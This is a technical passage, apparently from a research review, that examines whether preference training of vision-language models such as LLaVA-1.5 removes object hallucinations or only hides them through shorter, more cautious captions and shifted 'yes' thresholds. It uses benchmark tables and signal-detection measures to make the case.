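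During DPO, the margin grew faster for the easiest quarter of held-out pairs than for the hardest. The loss shifts weight away from pairs the model already ranks correctly, but slowly. In the worked example, the pair's weight, σ(−m), falls only from 0.50 to 0.45 while the false phrase becomes six times less likely. This is good evidence that easy pairs dominate training. Qiu and colleagues did not sort the pairs by how expected the false object was, so it is an inference that plausible objects are mostly in the hard pairs.

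Their fix multiplies m by a factor that ranges from 1 for the hardest pairs to 2 for the easiest, so an easy pair reaches a low loss after a smaller change to the model. At first this strengthens the push from easy pairs. By the formula, the push from the easiest pairs becomes weaker than that from the hardest pairs at the same m only when m passes about 0.88. On AMBER, a benchmark of image descriptions, LLaVA-1.5 included a hallucination in 28.0% of its responses after this training and 35.7% after ordinary DPO, with nearly the same coverage. Deleting the easiest 10%, 25% or 50% of pairs instead gave no consistent improvement.

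Training on harder pairs does not always give better results, however. The researchers split the data into quarters by difficulty and trained a separate model on each. With difficulty ranked using LLaVA-1.5, false objects appeared in 47% of responses from the model trained on the hardest quarter, compared with 42% for the next hardest. The researchers suspect that some of the hardest pairs are mislabelled, with a "rejected" response that is actually correct. The evidence for this explanation is mixed, because with CLIP's ranking the model trained on the hardest quarter had the lowest rate of false objects.

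A correctly labelled pair can also teach a model little if the model would never have made the mistake. For example, Hu and colleagues found that MiniGPT-4 described clouds that weren't in the images. Training mPLUG-Owl to avoid that mistake would leave most of its own errors uncorrected.

No experiment here isolates the effect of training a model on its own errors. Using DPO on answers from many models, Wang and colleagues reduced the share of LLaVA-1.5's responses that contained false objects from 55% to 49%. Ko and colleagues used pairs that Peng and colleagues had made from LLaVA-1.5's own output, and reduced the share from 53% to 27%. But the two datasets also differ in their prompts, labels and length. Adding accurate descriptions to the second dataset lowered the share to 6%, so the source of the responses is clearly not all that matters. It is plausible that training on a model's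 own errors works better, but for image descriptions this remains largely conjecture.

Most pairs also differ in more words than the one about the chairs. Two separately written descriptions differ in nearly every word, and all those differences affect the loss. Yoon, Song and Park (2025), in *Stop learning it all to mitigate visual hallucination*, compute the loss only on the mistaken words and their corrections, such as "11:20" and "15:26" for a clock. They also contrast the image with a copy in which the relevant object is masked. After this training, both LLaVA-1.5 and Qwen-VL-Chat mentioned fewer objects that weren't in the image, but Qwen-VL-Chat scored lower on POPE and on all four general tests. Restricting the loss would change little for the chair pair, because the shared words already cancel.

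### Repairs that contrast images or context

Wang and colleagues add a second kind of pair to DPO, which keeps the response the same and changes the image:

image loss = −log σ(β [log (π(y⁺ | v, x) / π_ref(y⁺ | v, x)) − log (π(y⁺ | v⁻, x) / π_ref(y⁺ | v⁻, x))])

where v⁻ is a randomly cropped copy of v. This loss falls when the preferred response becomes more probable with the full image than with the crop. A further term discourages the preferred response from losing probability, which ordinary DPO allows as long as the rejected response loses more.

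Bunny included a false object in 27% of its responses when trained with both terms, compared with 44% under ordinary DPO. Removing the image pairs raised the figure to 40%, so they account for most of the improvement. Using an unrelated picture as v⁻ gave 41%, apparently because it was too easy to distinguish from the original.

The method doesn't target expected objects, and it is particularly weak when they are absent. In the dining room example, the preferred response mentions a table and a vase. An image pair can tie those words to the picture, but it doesn't train the model to recognise that there are no chairs.

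Ko and colleagues' method, context-calibrated DPO, adds one term that rewards a larger contextual preference gain and another that applies DPO without the description. Neither term helped alone. Together they lowered the share of responses with a false object from 5.9% to 4.8% for LLaVA-1.5 and from 2.5% to 1.6% for a small Qwen2-VL model. If the test used its usual 300 images, each improvement is about three responses, too few to say much about how the terms interact. Adding noise to the image instead of removing the description worked about as well on that test, but led to slightly more hallucinations on AMBER than training without the method. The method doesn't single out expected objects either.

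*Staying VIGILant* (Xiao, Liu and colleagues, 2026) compares the normal model with a "blind" version in which the text cannot draw on the image. Its counterfactual visual alignment penalises the model when the preferred response is nearly as probable in the blind version. A model also writes the rejected responses to include plausible details that are absent from the image, so the training partly targets expected objects. In the ablation, the F1 score (which combines precision and recall) on POPE's random questions was 88.5 with the full method, 85.3 without the blind comparison and 86.5 without the plausible errors.

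These results should be read with caution. The paper gives identical adversarial POPE scores for two different base models, before training, after DPO and after the full method. Some figures it labels as hallucination rates also match quality scores in Qiu and colleagues' paper, where higher is better.

The blind comparison can also miss plausible errors. An image of a dining room makes "chairs" more probable than no image does, even when the room has none. A model can therefore depend heavily on the image and still infer chairs from the type of room.

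### Repairs aimed at expected objects

A more direct test would compare a room with chairs to the same room without them, for the same response "A wooden table with a vase and two chairs." With the probabilities in the first table, the model that has tied "chairs" to the image gets a margin of

0.1 × [log(0.60/0.60) − log(0.05/0.30)] ≈ 0.18

while the model that avoids the word everywhere gets

0.1 × [log(0.10/0.60) − log(0.05/0.30)] = 0

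This contrast rewards only the model that distinguishes the two rooms.

Yang and colleagues make counterfactual images of this kind. They mask an object until a detector can no longer find it, have the model describe the result ten times, and keep the image if at least five descriptions still mention the object. The masked objects in the images they keep tend to be typical of the scene, such as a sink in a bathroom or a boat at a waterfront. The researchers' main method uses these images for ordinary DPO. The model writes alternative next sentences about a masked image, and the detector determines which one mentions an object that isn't there.

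On about 800 masked images that had caused errors in several models, LLaVA-1.5-7B named the missing object in 69% of its descriptions before training and 19% afterwards. With Peng and colleagues' method, the figure was 39%. The improvement is large, but both the training and the test used masked images, and the masked object was always absent. A model could therefore do well by naming fewer objects whenever an image contains a mask, or by naming expected objects less often whether or not they are present.

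The researchers also tried the masked image as v⁻, with the original as v. This added to the improvement from Peng and colleagues' method, reducing its 39% to 9%, but scores on general tests fell slightly. Yang and colleagues explain that the loss penalises the whole response for the masked image, including the parts that are still true of it. If a response mentions a table, a vase and chairs, and only the chairs are masked, the loss makes the mention of the table less probable too. They warn that this may make the model briefer and more conservative.

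Lu and colleagues instead write expected objects into the rejected response. They first use the model's own captions to build a graph that links objects by how often they appear together. They then pick a sentence to replace, favouring later ones, and choose an unmentioned object that often appears with those in the caption. The model completes a sentence that begins, for example, "There is a chair", without access to the image. The table shows the results for LLaVA-1.5 when they varied the inserted error.

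| Inserted error | Responses with a false object after training |
|---|---|
| none (original model) | 51.0% |
| sentence about a co-occurring object | 38.1% |
| sentence about a random object | 44.4% |
| name of a co-occurring object swapped into the caption | 49.6% |
| sentence with no chosen object | 66.7% |

Training on co-occurring objects gave about twice the improvement that training on random ones did, which is the clearest evidence here that expected objects in particular help. Swapping in single words barely helped. The researchers think this was because the resulting mistakes were so out of place that the model had little to learn from them.

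However, the method only checks that the inserted object is missing from the caption, not from the image. Suppose 80% of dining rooms have chairs, and captions mention chairs in 80% of those rooms and never in the others. Of 100 captions, 36 would leave out chairs, and 16 of those 36 would describe rooms that have them. When the method inserted a chair, it would therefore teach the model to reject a true statement 44% of the time. A random object such as a giraffe would almost never cause this problem.

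## Does preference training remove these errors or hide them?

Suppose a model describes 100 dining rooms, 80 with chairs and 20 without. It mentions chairs in 72 of the rooms that have them and in 10 of those that don't. After preference training, it mentions chairs in only 3 of the 20 rooms without them. Whether the training removed the error depends on how the descriptions of the 80 rooms with chairs changed. The table shows two possibilities, again with invented numbers.

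| Model | Mentions chairs, 80 rooms with chairs | Mentions chairs, 20 rooms without | False share of chair mentions |
|---|---|---|---|
| before training | 72 | 10 | 12% |
| answers follow the image better | 72 | 3 | 4% |
| same evidence, higher threshold | 49 | 3 | 6% |

The second row shows errors being removed, since the model makes fewer false reports at equal coverage and its d′ rises from about 1.3 to 2.3. In the third row, the false share halves even though d′ stays at 1.3 and only the criterion moves.

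A model can also hide errors by stopping sooner. False objects tend to come late in a description, so cutting the end lowers the share of mentions that are false. Mentioning everything less often would not lower that share. If the model mentioned chairs half as often in both kinds of room, 12% of its chair mentions would still be false. Finally, a model can learn to leave chairs out of its captions but still answer "yes" when asked whether there are any.

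### Fewer objects in the captions

Lee (2026), in *Say Less, Hallucinate Less?*, tested four public versions of LLaVA-1.5-7B that other groups had preference-trained. RLAIF-V learned from the judgments of open models, CHAIR-DPO from response pairs ranked by CHAIR score, CSR from the model's own ratings adjusted with CLIP, and HA-DPO from pairs whose rejected responses contained inserted errors. Each version described 500 MSCOCO photographs in detail.

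| Model | CHAIRi | Object recall | Object types per caption | Words per caption |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5-7B | 14.4% | 80.5% | 3.2 | 90 |
| RLAIF-V | 3.4% | 68.4% | 2.2 | 93 |
| CHAIR-DPO | 3.9% | 65.1% | 2.1 | 78 |
| CSR | 5.5% | 66.0% | 2.2 | 75 |
| HA-DPO | 12.1% | 76.2% | 2.8 | 84 |

All four versions made fewer false mentions, but they also named fewer of the objects that were there. Lee combined the two results in an F1 score that counts each type of object once per caption. No version had a significantly higher F1 than the original model. On a second set of 500 photographs, CSR's F1 was significantly lower than the original model's.

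An F1 score weights precision and recall equally. A user might reasonably care more about false objects than omissions, though a blind person who asks whether the path is clear may not. Lee therefore also compared the models without deciding how many omissions are as bad as one false object.

### Stopping the original model early

A language model ends its text by producing an end token, which is a candidate alongside ordinary words at every step. To make the original model stop sooner, Lee added a constant b to this token's score and increased b until the model's recall matched that of a trained version. The remaining difference in CHAIRi was the part of the improvement that early stopping could not reproduce.

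The models used greedy decoding, which means that they always chose the most probable token. This makes the comparison cheap. The caption with constant b is simply the original caption, cut at the first step where

log P(end) + b ≥ log P(most probable other token)

If, after some sentence, the most probable next word has a probability of 0.9 and the end token 0.05, any b above log(0.9/0.05), or about 2.9, ends the caption there. One set of full captions therefore gives the original model's hallucination rate at every lower level of recall, which Lee calls the stopping curve. The comparison uses three quantities:

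raw gain = CHAIRi(original) − CHAIRi(trained)

gain at equal recall = CHAIRi(original, stopped early) − CHAIRi(trained)

share reproduced = 1 − gain at equal recall / raw gain

RLAIF-V lowered CHAIRi by 11.0 points, from 14.4% to 3.4%. Stopping the original model early enough to match RLAIF-V's recall lowered CHAIRi to about 7.7%. Early stopping therefore reproduced 61% of the improvement without any training, leaving RLAIF-V with a gain of 4.3 points.

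| Version | Gain at equal recall, first set | Share reproduced | Gain at equal recall, second set | Share reproduced |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RLAIF-V | 4.3 points | 61% | 5.0 points | 58% |
| CHAIR-DPO | 2.4 points | 77% | 4.6 points | 61% |
| CSR | 1.3 points | 86% | 2.5 points | 74% |
| HA-DPO | −1.5 points | – | 1.1 points | – |

HA-DPO's remaining gain was indistinguishable from zero on both sets. When Lee simply asked the original model to describe the image "briefly", its CHAIRi was 11.5% and its recall 79.0%, both better than HA-DPO's. The same was true on AMBER.

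The comparison shows that most of the fall in CHAIRi would be possible with no improvement in how the model uses the image. This doesn't mean that training taught these models to stop early, since their captions were 1.3 to 1.8 times as long as the shortened captions with the same recall. For CSR, even the small remaining gain is doubtful. CHAIRi counts every mention, so repeated references to the same real table lower a caption's error rate. At equal recall, 21% of CSR's captions contained a false object, compared with 20% of the shortened ones. For RLAIF-V the figures were 15% and 22%, so its advantage doesn't depend on repetition.

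The share of the gain that early stopping reproduces also depends on the benchmark. On AMBER's images, RLAIF-V's coverage fell by only 1.8 points, and early stopping reproduced just 20% of its gain. Early stopping reproduced 64% of the gain for CHAIR-DPO and all of it (103%) for CSR.

Lee chose to study versions that had lost recall. A fifth version, POVID, had not lost recall, but its CHAIRi was less than a point better than the original model's. The results therefore show how to interpret a fall in hallucinations when recall also falls, but not how often preference training causes both.

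### Why the length of a caption is a poor guide

Comparing captions of equal length, a common check for whether a model hallucinates less by saying less, would have missed most of the problem. When Lee stopped the original model at the trained versions' word counts instead of their recall, it reproduced only 0 to 24% of the trained versions' gains. RLAIF-V's captions were slightly longer than the original model's but named a third fewer types of object, so matching their length left the original captions unchanged.

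If the trained versions had merely stopped too soon, they should have named the missing objects when allowed to continue. Lee tested this by making the end token less probable. CHAIR-DPO's captions grew from 78 words to 117 on average, but only 38 of the 989 added object mentions named a new type of object. The rest returned to things the caption had already covered. RLAIF-V, CHAIR-DPO and CSR recovered between 2% and 9% of their lost recall in this way. (The figures exclude settings at which many captions ran into the 512-token limit.)

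HA-DPO, which had lost less, recovered 58%. When Lee raised its recall to match the original model's, its false objects came back too. With each object type counted once per caption, its hallucination rate was no longer lower than the original's, although most of these captions had reached the length limit and become very repetitive.

The other three versions seem to have become less likely to name certain objects at any point in a caption. About 73% of the object types in the original model's captions were in the photographs, but the figure was only 39% to 42% for the types that a trained version left out, so most of what training removed was wrong. But a higher threshold for naming objects also removes more false objects than true ones, as in the dining room example, so this selectivity alone doesn't show that a model uses the image better.

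Lee also tried adding the missing objects back, starting with those the original model had been most confident about. This brought the recall of the three versions to within a point of the original's. Their share of false object types was still lower than the original's, by 5.2 points for RLAIF-V, 1.9 for CHAIR-DPO and 1.1 for CSR. The method is a weak fix because more than half of the added objects were false. However, about half of the real objects the trained versions missed were in a caption the original model had already written.

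### Asking about the objects directly

Yes/no questions are a separate test because a model can't avoid them by leaving something out. On POPE, the trained versions were no more accurate than the original model, except for CSR, which was negligibly more accurate on one set of questions. RLAIF-V, the best of them at captions, was 3.4 to 5.6 points less accurate than the original.

Lee then shifted the original model's threshold for answering "yes" until it did so as often as each trained version. In every comparison, the two models' accuracy was within 0.8 points, and they gave the same answer to between 94% and 99% of the questions. Training's effect on these answers was therefore almost entirely a shift in this threshold.

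The published accuracies and "yes" rates also determine the hit and false-alarm rates. In the table, the expected objects and the values of d′ and c are from POPE's adversarial setting.

| Model | Present objects affirmed | False alarms, random object | False alarms, expected object | d′ | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5-7B | 79% | 2.2% | 8.8% | 2.2 | 0.3 |
| RLAIF-V | 66% | 0.7% | 2.9% | 2.3 | 0.7 |
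| CHAIR-DPO | 77% | 1.7% | 7.5% | 2.2 | 0.3 |
| CSR | 79% | 2.0% | 8.6% | 2.2 | 0.3 |
| HA-DPO | 75% | 1.6% | 7.5% | 2.1 | 0.4 |

CSR's results come closest to the third kind of hiding. The CSR-trained model's captions contained far fewer false objects than the original model's, but it answered "yes" almost as often when asked about expected objects that were absent. CHAIR-DPO's results are similar. The two tests used different photographs and objects, so these results don't prove that the specific errors missing from the captions still appear under questioning. Showing that would require asking each trained model about the false objects it had stopped mentioning.

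RLAIF-V gave fewer false alarms about expected objects, and its expectation effect fell from 6.6 points to 2.2. But the original model had nearly the same accuracy when its threshold was shifted to give the same "yes" rate, so its false-alarm rate must also have been nearly the same. A model can show a smaller expectation effect only because it answers "yes" less often.

POPE may also be too easy to reveal much. On HalluScope, LLaVA-1.5 wrongly reported 45% of the expected but absent objects as present, five times its false-alarm rate on POPE, so a real improvement could be easier to detect on harder questions.

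### The case for real improvement

The strongest evidence that training can do more than make a model cautious comes from an experiment in which Lee swapped the photographs. The original model's captions contained 3,177 true object mentions and 534 false ones. Lee fed these captions to each trained version and recorded how training had changed the probability of each object word.

RLAIF-V made the false objects about 1,000 times less probable and the true ones about 15 times less probable (geometric means), which shifted the odds in favour of true objects by a factor of 67. When Lee repeated the test with a photograph of something else, the factor fell to 2.3, so RLAIF-V must have been using the right photograph to tell true objects from false ones. The 15-fold drop for true objects also fits the model's lower recall.

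For CHAIR-DPO, the factor was only 1.7 with both the right and the wrong photograph. CSR and HA-DPO favoured true objects slightly more with the wrong photograph than with the right one. Anything these versions had learned about the original model's errors evidently concerned the text, such as how late a word came or what kind of sentence it was in. That knowledge could be useful, but it would not enable a model to tell a dining room with chairs from one without.

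This seems to conflict with CHAIR-DPO's gain of 2.4 to 4.6 points at equal recall. One explanation is that a model that knows which mentions are risky can choose what to leave out better than one that just stops early. Another is that the swap test missed some of the improvement because it used captions the original model had written, and a trained version may use the image to avoid writing such sentences.

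In *Mitigating Hallucinations in Multimodal LLMs via Object-aware Preference Optimization*, Compagnoni, Caffagni and colleagues (2025) introduced CHAIR-DPO and measured coverage. They had the model write two answers about each image, used an object detector to compute CHAIRi for both, and preferred the answer with the lower score. Since CHAIR ignores omissions, one would expect this training to reduce coverage.

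On AMBER, preference training cut the share of responses with a hallucination from 35.0% to 18.4% in the mildest version and 14.7% in the strongest, while coverage fell slightly, from 51.7% to 48.7% and 46.6%. The strongest version uses the smallest β in the DPO loss, which lets the model move furthest from where it started. With a newer language model in place of Vicuna, the same method cut hallucinated responses from 38.4% to between 14.2% and 17.1% and lowered coverage by 2.5 to 3.8 points. Another method, REVERSE, reduced LLaVA-1.5's hallucination rate to 10.2%, but coverage fell to 26.9%.

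Compagnoni and colleagues reasonably describe their result as a good balance. But according to Lee's stopping curve, the original model could have achieved about 64% of the strongest CHAIR-DPO version's fall in AMBER's CHAIR score by stopping early. Compagnoni and colleagues' comparison also includes MFPO, a preference method that raised LLaVA-1.5's coverage to 55.7% while lowering the share of hallucinated responses to 22.5%. Early stopping cannot raise coverage, since it never adds an object. MFPO's hallucination figures are less impressive than CHAIR-DPO's, but its combined results are better evidence that preference training removes errors.

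The results on context blindness also offer some indirect support. Ko and colleagues found that, among several models, the ones whose preference for the accurate response grew most when they received a description of the image also hallucinated least. But the study did not compare the models at equal coverage, so the correlation could partly reflect how much each model described.

### Methods that leave the model unchanged

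The same pattern appears in methods that change how a model chooses its words without training it. In *Does Playing it Safe Count as Faithfulness?*, Fazli, Mansouri and colleagues (2026) applied six of these methods to LLaVA-1.5, LLaVA-NeXT and InstructBLIP. Two contrast the model's predictions with and without a clear image, as NoLan does. The other four adjust attention or hidden states.

For LLaVA-NeXT, the share of captions with a false object had a correlation of 0.73 with object recall, and the corresponding correlation on AMBER was 0.70. The contrastive methods made the model name more objects, both true and false. A method called AFTER had the lowest hallucination rate on AMBER but also reduced coverage. Fazli and colleagues call this "risk suppression", and say the term describes the scores without explaining why each method produces them.

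These correlations are rough because they compare only six methods and the original model. Two of the methods, CAAC and CEI, did lower hallucination on CHAIR while keeping recall the same. Both come from Fazli's own group, so an independent test would be useful. No method improved both measures, but that standard is stricter than necessary, because making fewer errors at equal recall would already count as removing them.

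If these methods made models use images better, they should also help with other visual questions. On MMStar, a benchmark that excludes questions a model can answer without the image, only 2 of the 18 combinations of method and model gained more than a point in fine-grained perception, and most lost accuracy. One method raised InstructBLIP's coarse perception score by 7.2 points but lowered its mathematics score by 4.4. The researchers used each method's published settings without tuning them for new models, which may have lowered accuracy somewhat.

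### Can training change the answer but not the evidence?

Preference training could remove these errors without improving the model's vision. If the model's hidden states already distinguish rooms with chairs from rooms without them, training could teach it to use that information in its answers. It would then make fewer errors at equal coverage with an unchanged encoder.

*Represented but misread* (Laubrock, 2026) examined this possibility in text-only models by comparing six base models, which had only learned to predict text, with the assistants their developers had made from them. One task was to judge whether a German text came from a person or an AI. Linear probes separated the two kinds of text well in every model, but the models' own answers were mostly poor and got worse after the additional training, with an average change in d′ of −0.34. Several models rated human texts as more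 AI-like than AI texts, which a shift in criterion cannot produce.

Training helped with the other main task, judging negated statements such as "The city of Bokaro is not in China." Probes could identify the true statements perfectly in all six base models, but two of those models answered badly, with a d′ of 0.8 for OLMo 2 and −0.9 for Apertus. After training, OLMo 2 rose to 3.1 and Apertus to 4.5, the highest value the test could register. So training made answers follow the available information much more closely in this task, but less closely in the other.

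Most of the change came from supervised fine-tuning, in which a model imitates example answers, and preference training usually added little. On textbook summaries, for example, OLMo 2's d′ for authorship fell from −0.12 to −0.50 after supervised fine-tuning and was −0.46 after preference training with DPO. The study is therefore better evidence that training *can* repair or damage how a model uses information it already has than that preference training in particular does.

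Laubrock also measured how much the models relied on a prior. The prompt stated that either 20% or 80% of the texts came from an AI. By Bayes' rule, raising the figure from 20% to 80% should multiply the odds of "AI" by 16. The odds rose by a factor of 1.2 to 4 in the base models, and by a factor of at least 39 in five of the six trained models. The trained models gave more extreme odds in general, which accounts for some of the difference, and the size of the effect depended on the wording. A prior stated in a prompt is also different from one learned from photographs. Still, the results give reason to doubt that training an assistant makes it rely less on what it expects.

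In a final experiment, Laubrock fine-tuned OLMo 2 with about 2,000 correctly labelled news texts added to its training data. It became nearly perfect at recognising AI-written news and much better with textbook summaries. With short chat messages it did worse than chance, apparently because the features that mark AI news articles don't mark AI chat messages. If object hallucination behaves similarly, a model trained on corrected errors about dining rooms might improve on kitchens but get worse on other kinds of images, such as X-rays or charts.

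### Newer models

LLaVA-1.5 dates from 2023, and Lee tested it with one prompt and 80 types of object. *SARGO* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) provides some evidence from newer models. The team trained two sizes of Qwen3-VL and a small Gemma 3 model with three variants of DPO and with their own method. The table shows results for the 4-billion-parameter Qwen3-VL.

| Training | CHAIRi | Object recall | Coverage on AMBER |
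|---|---|---|---|
| none | 10.3% | 75.7% | 74.2% |
| mDPO | 9.0% | 73.0% | 68.8% |
| OPA-DPO | 8.7% | 71.5% | 66.6% |
| SymMPO | 9.0% | 72.7% | 66.9% |
| SARGO | 5.8% | 75.9% | 76.2% |
| SARGO, no reward for coverage | 5.4% | 68.3% | 62.3% |
| SARGO, no check on length and repetition | 3.0% | 72.7% | 58.0% |

The three DPO variants slightly reduced false mentions and also reduced mentions of real objects, as the older versions had. Results were similar for the larger Qwen3-VL. Gemma 3 was a partial exception because SymMPO lowered its CHAIRi from 11.2% to 9.2% without reducing its recall. Nobody has computed stopping curves for these models, so it is unknown how much of each gain early stopping could reproduce.

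SARGO is a form of reinforcement learning that scores each description for both false objects and coverage. It measures coverage against the model's own description from before training, and a description that omits objects from the earlier one also gets less credit for accuracy. SARGO also compares each word's probability with and without access to the photograph's annotations. Words that the annotations support get more of the reward when a description is good and less of the penalty when it is bad, so the model doesn't learn to avoid "table" because "chairs" was wrong.

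The result is the clearest case of training removing errors without reducing coverage, since CHAIRi fell by almost half and recall was unchanged. The last two rows of the table show that the same method can easily hide errors instead. Without the reward for coverage, CHAIRi fell slightly further, but the model named far fewer real objects. Without the check on length, the model had the best hallucination score of all because its answers had become extremely short.

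Some of the improvement in SARGO's model may come from learning which objects MSCOCO's annotators list. Its reward came from annotated MSCOCO photographs, and CHAIRi and recall were measured on much the same types of object, although in new photographs. Coverage also rose on AMBER, which has its own images and annotations, so this is unlikely to be the whole explanation. Swapping the photographs, as Lee did, would have shown more directly whether the model was relying on them, but Li and colleagues did not do this.

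Larger models can have the same problem. *ClaimDiff-RL* (2026) trained captioners based on Qwen3-VL-32B, with Gemini 3 Pro as the judge. It reports that when the judge gave each caption a single overall score, hallucinations fell quickly, but captions became much shorter and omitted more facts. On a separate benchmark, the score for counting objects fell from 44.1 to 31.1 when the judge had no reference caption. When the judge instead checked individual claims and recorded false statements and omissions separately, the counting score rose to 49.8.

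Even then, penalising serious errors more heavily reduced the average number of hallucinations per caption from 2.18 to 1.32 but increased the average number of missing facts from 0.49 to 0.92. Gemini 3 Pro also judged the hallucinations and omissions in the final test, so the trained models may have learned which errors it misses, although human experts agreed with 87% of the labels they checked. *BalCapRL* (2026) found a similar drift towards captions shorter than the original model's, and prevented it only by withholding reward from captions below a minimum length.

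None of these caption tests sorted the false objects by how expected they were. A model's total could fall by half because it stopped mentioning unexpected objects, such as frisbees and umbrellas, even if it still reported chairs that weren't there whenever it saw a table. The reduction may also include expected objects, since they make up so many of the errors that a large drop would be hard to achieve without affecting them. Of the results for preference-trained models in this section, only Lee's POPE scores separate expected objects from random ones, and those come from the oldest model.

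## Which measures distinguish removal from hiding?

Suppose a model answers "yes" for 90% of the photographs that contain a chair and 30% of those without one. Its d′ is about 1.81 and its c is about −0.38. After preference training, it answers "yes" for only 11% of the photographs without a chair. We can't tell from that false-alarm rate alone whether training removed the errors or hid them.

The formulas for d′ and c also work in reverse. If the evidence for present objects and for absent ones has the same spread, then, as *Discovering Structurally Plausible and Interpretable Cognitive Models with Large Language Models* (2026) sets out for a memory test,

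H = Φ(d′/2 − c)

F = Φ(−d′/2 − c)

where Φ is the inverse of z and turns a position on the bell curve back into a proportion. The table compares a model that only moves its threshold to +0.30 with one that keeps all its hits.

| Model | H | F | d′ | c | Accuracy, half the objects present |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| before training | 0.90 | 0.30 | 1.81 | −0.38 | 80% |
| errors hidden | 0.73 | 0.11 | 1.81 | +0.30 | 81% |
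| errors removed | 0.90 | 0.11 | 2.51 | −0.03 | 90% |

Accuracy rises slightly even when the errors are only hidden, because the model's original threshold for answering "yes" was too low for a test in which half the correct answers are "no". Researchers should therefore report hits as well as false alarms.

### Confidence curves and a sham treatment

A model's "yes" rate reflects one threshold. If researchers record the probability of "yes" for every question, they can plot the hit rate against the false-alarm rate at every threshold. Removal raises the resulting curve, whereas hiding only moves the model to a different point on its old one. In the example, at an 11% false-alarm rate, the original model would have a hit rate of 73% and the improved model 90%. Comparing curves is safer than comparing single values of d′, because d′ can change along one curve when the two kinds of evidence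 differ in spread. The curves are less useful for models that reason in text first, because the probability of "yes" may be close to 0 or 1 by the time they answer.

Yin, Si and Wang (2025), in *The Mirage of Performance Gains*, show how easily a change in the threshold for answering "yes" can be mistaken for a real fix. They examined visual contrastive decoding (VCD), which contrasts a model's predictions for a clear image with those for a distorted one. The table gives the accuracies they report for LLaVA-1.5 on POPE questions. The other columns are calculated from those accuracies and the overall "yes" rates. GQA is another collection of annotated photographs.

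| Questions | Method | Accuracy | Present objects affirmed | False alarms | d′ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MSCOCO, random | ordinary | 87.1% | 76% | 2% | 2.75 |
| MSCOCO, random | VCD | 88.6% | 85% | 8% | 2.46 |
| GQA, adversarial | ordinary | 80.9% | 85% | 23% | 1.77 |
| GQA, adversarial | VCD | 78.0% | 91% | 35% | 1.74 |

VCD, a method meant to reduce hallucination, raised LLaVA-1.5's accuracy on the MSCOCO questions but made false reports of absent objects nearly four times as common. The model had been answering "no" too often, and VCD shifted its answers towards "yes". The same shift lowered accuracy on the GQA questions, where the model already answered "yes" too often.

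Yin and colleagues then built two sham treatments. One added a request to answer "yes" if possible, and the other changed the answer to "yes" whenever the probabilities of "yes" and "no" were close. Neither could improve the model's vision, but both raised POPE scores about as much as contrastive decoding did. Preference training usually pushes the model toward "no", so its sham is the original model with a higher threshold for answering "yes", which Lee used as a control.

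### The expectation effect after training

A more specific test for schema-consistent errors is whether the expectation effect shrinks, but a higher threshold also shrinks it. Suppose the 30% false-alarm rate before training was for expected objects and the rate for unexpected objects was 5%, an expectation effect of 25 points. If only the threshold changes, as in the second row of the first table, the rates fall to 11% and 1%, and the effect to about 10 points.

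Converting the rates with z corrects for this:

adjusted effect = z(F for expected objects) − z(F for unexpected objects)

The adjusted effect is 1.12 both before and after the threshold moves. If training had instead lowered the rate for expected objects to 11% and left the other rate at 5%, the adjusted effect would be 0.42.

In Lee's results for RLAIF-V, the expectation effect on POPE fell by two-thirds, from 6.6 points to 2.2, but the adjusted effect fell only from 0.66 to 0.56. Even that small fall could be due to chance, because RLAIF-V's false-alarm rate for random objects is based on about ten errors.

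A model could also learn to say "no" specifically to expected objects. That would lower both versions of the effect, but the model would deny real chairs in dining rooms. To catch this, a test should measure hits separately for expected and unexpected objects. It should also match the expected and unexpected absent objects for how much they resemble something in the picture, because a shadow is easier to mistake for a chair leg than for a giraffe.

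### What AMBER's Cog score adds

Captions have no false-alarm rate of this kind, since nobody asks about each absent object. The AMBER benchmark offers a partial substitute. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *AMBER*, had annotators go through 1,004 images and list the objects in each. The annotators also listed "hallucinatory target objects", which were absent but which a model would be likely to imagine from the rest of the picture. For each description, AMBER computes CHAIRi, which it simply calls CHAIR, and a second score:

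Cog = target objects mentioned / all objects mentioned

It then averages each score over the images. Cog is short for cognition, because Wang and colleagues wanted to know whether models hallucinate as people do. But the lists record what annotators thought a model would hallucinate, and nobody checked them against the false reports people make, so Cog is better understood as a count of expected objects.

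Both scores have the same denominator, so subtracting Cog from CHAIR gives the rate for all other false objects. *PEA-DPO* (Feng, Wu and colleagues, 2026) reports both scores for many trained versions of LLaVA-1.5-7B. The paper's own method masks small random parts of an image, picks the masked copy that CLIP scores as least similar to the original, and trains the model to assign the preferred response a higher probability with the full image than with the masked copy.

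| Training | CHAIR | Cog | Other false objects | Coverage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| none | 7.8% | 4.2% | 3.6% | 51.0% |
| HA-DPO | 6.7% | 3.3% | 3.4% | 49.8% |
| mDPO | 4.4% | 2.4% | 2.0% | 52.4% |
| RLAIF-V | 3.0% | 1.0% | 2.0% | 50.4% |
| PEA-DPO | 1.9% | 0.6% | 1.3% | 46.7% |
| EOS | 5.1% | 2.0% | 3.1% | 49.1% |

PEA-DPO cut mentions of the target objects by 86% and of other false objects by 64%. RLAIF-V also cut mentions of the target objects more, while mDPO reduced both about equally. These results are evidence, at least for captions, against the worry that preference training mainly removes odd errors and leaves plausible ones.

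A larger drop in Cog than in other errors does not show that the models see better. EOS, a method that mainly teaches a model to end its descriptions sooner, cut target objects by 52% but other false objects by only 14%. Stopping early may therefore lower Cog more than other errors, perhaps because models add expected objects when they run out of things to describe. Gaps in the annotations could also make Cog drop more. If a model mentions a real object that the annotators overlooked, AMBER counts it among the other false objects, even though the mention is correct and training should not remove it.

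Feng and colleagues acknowledge that their model follows a "slightly conservative strategy". To show that it does not simply describe less, they compare its object recall on another benchmark, 52.3%, with 54.5% and 43.3% for two rival methods, but they do not give the original model's recall. When Lee stopped the original LLaVA-1.5 early enough to match CHAIR-DPO's coverage, which is almost the same as PEA-DPO's, its CHAIR score on AMBER was about 4.7%. As a rough estimate, early stopping would therefore reproduce about half of PEA-DPO's improvement. The two studies may have used different prompts, so this estimate could be quite inaccurate.

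In the same comparison, 75% of Gemini 2.5 Pro's descriptions contained at least one hallucination, against 10% of PEA-DPO's. Gemini also named 78% of the annotated objects, while PEA-DPO named 47%. The hallucination rate doesn't count omissions, so which model a user should prefer depends on how much omissions matter to them.

### Scoring faithfulness and coverage together

Qiu, Hu and colleagues (2024), in *VALOR-EVAL*, score both sides of this trade-off on images chosen to provoke schema-consistent errors. They looked in GQA for objects that usually appear with some companion, then picked images in which the companion was missing. GPT-4 extracts the objects, attributes and relations from a model's description and matches them to human annotations. Then

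faithfulness = described features that match the image / all described features

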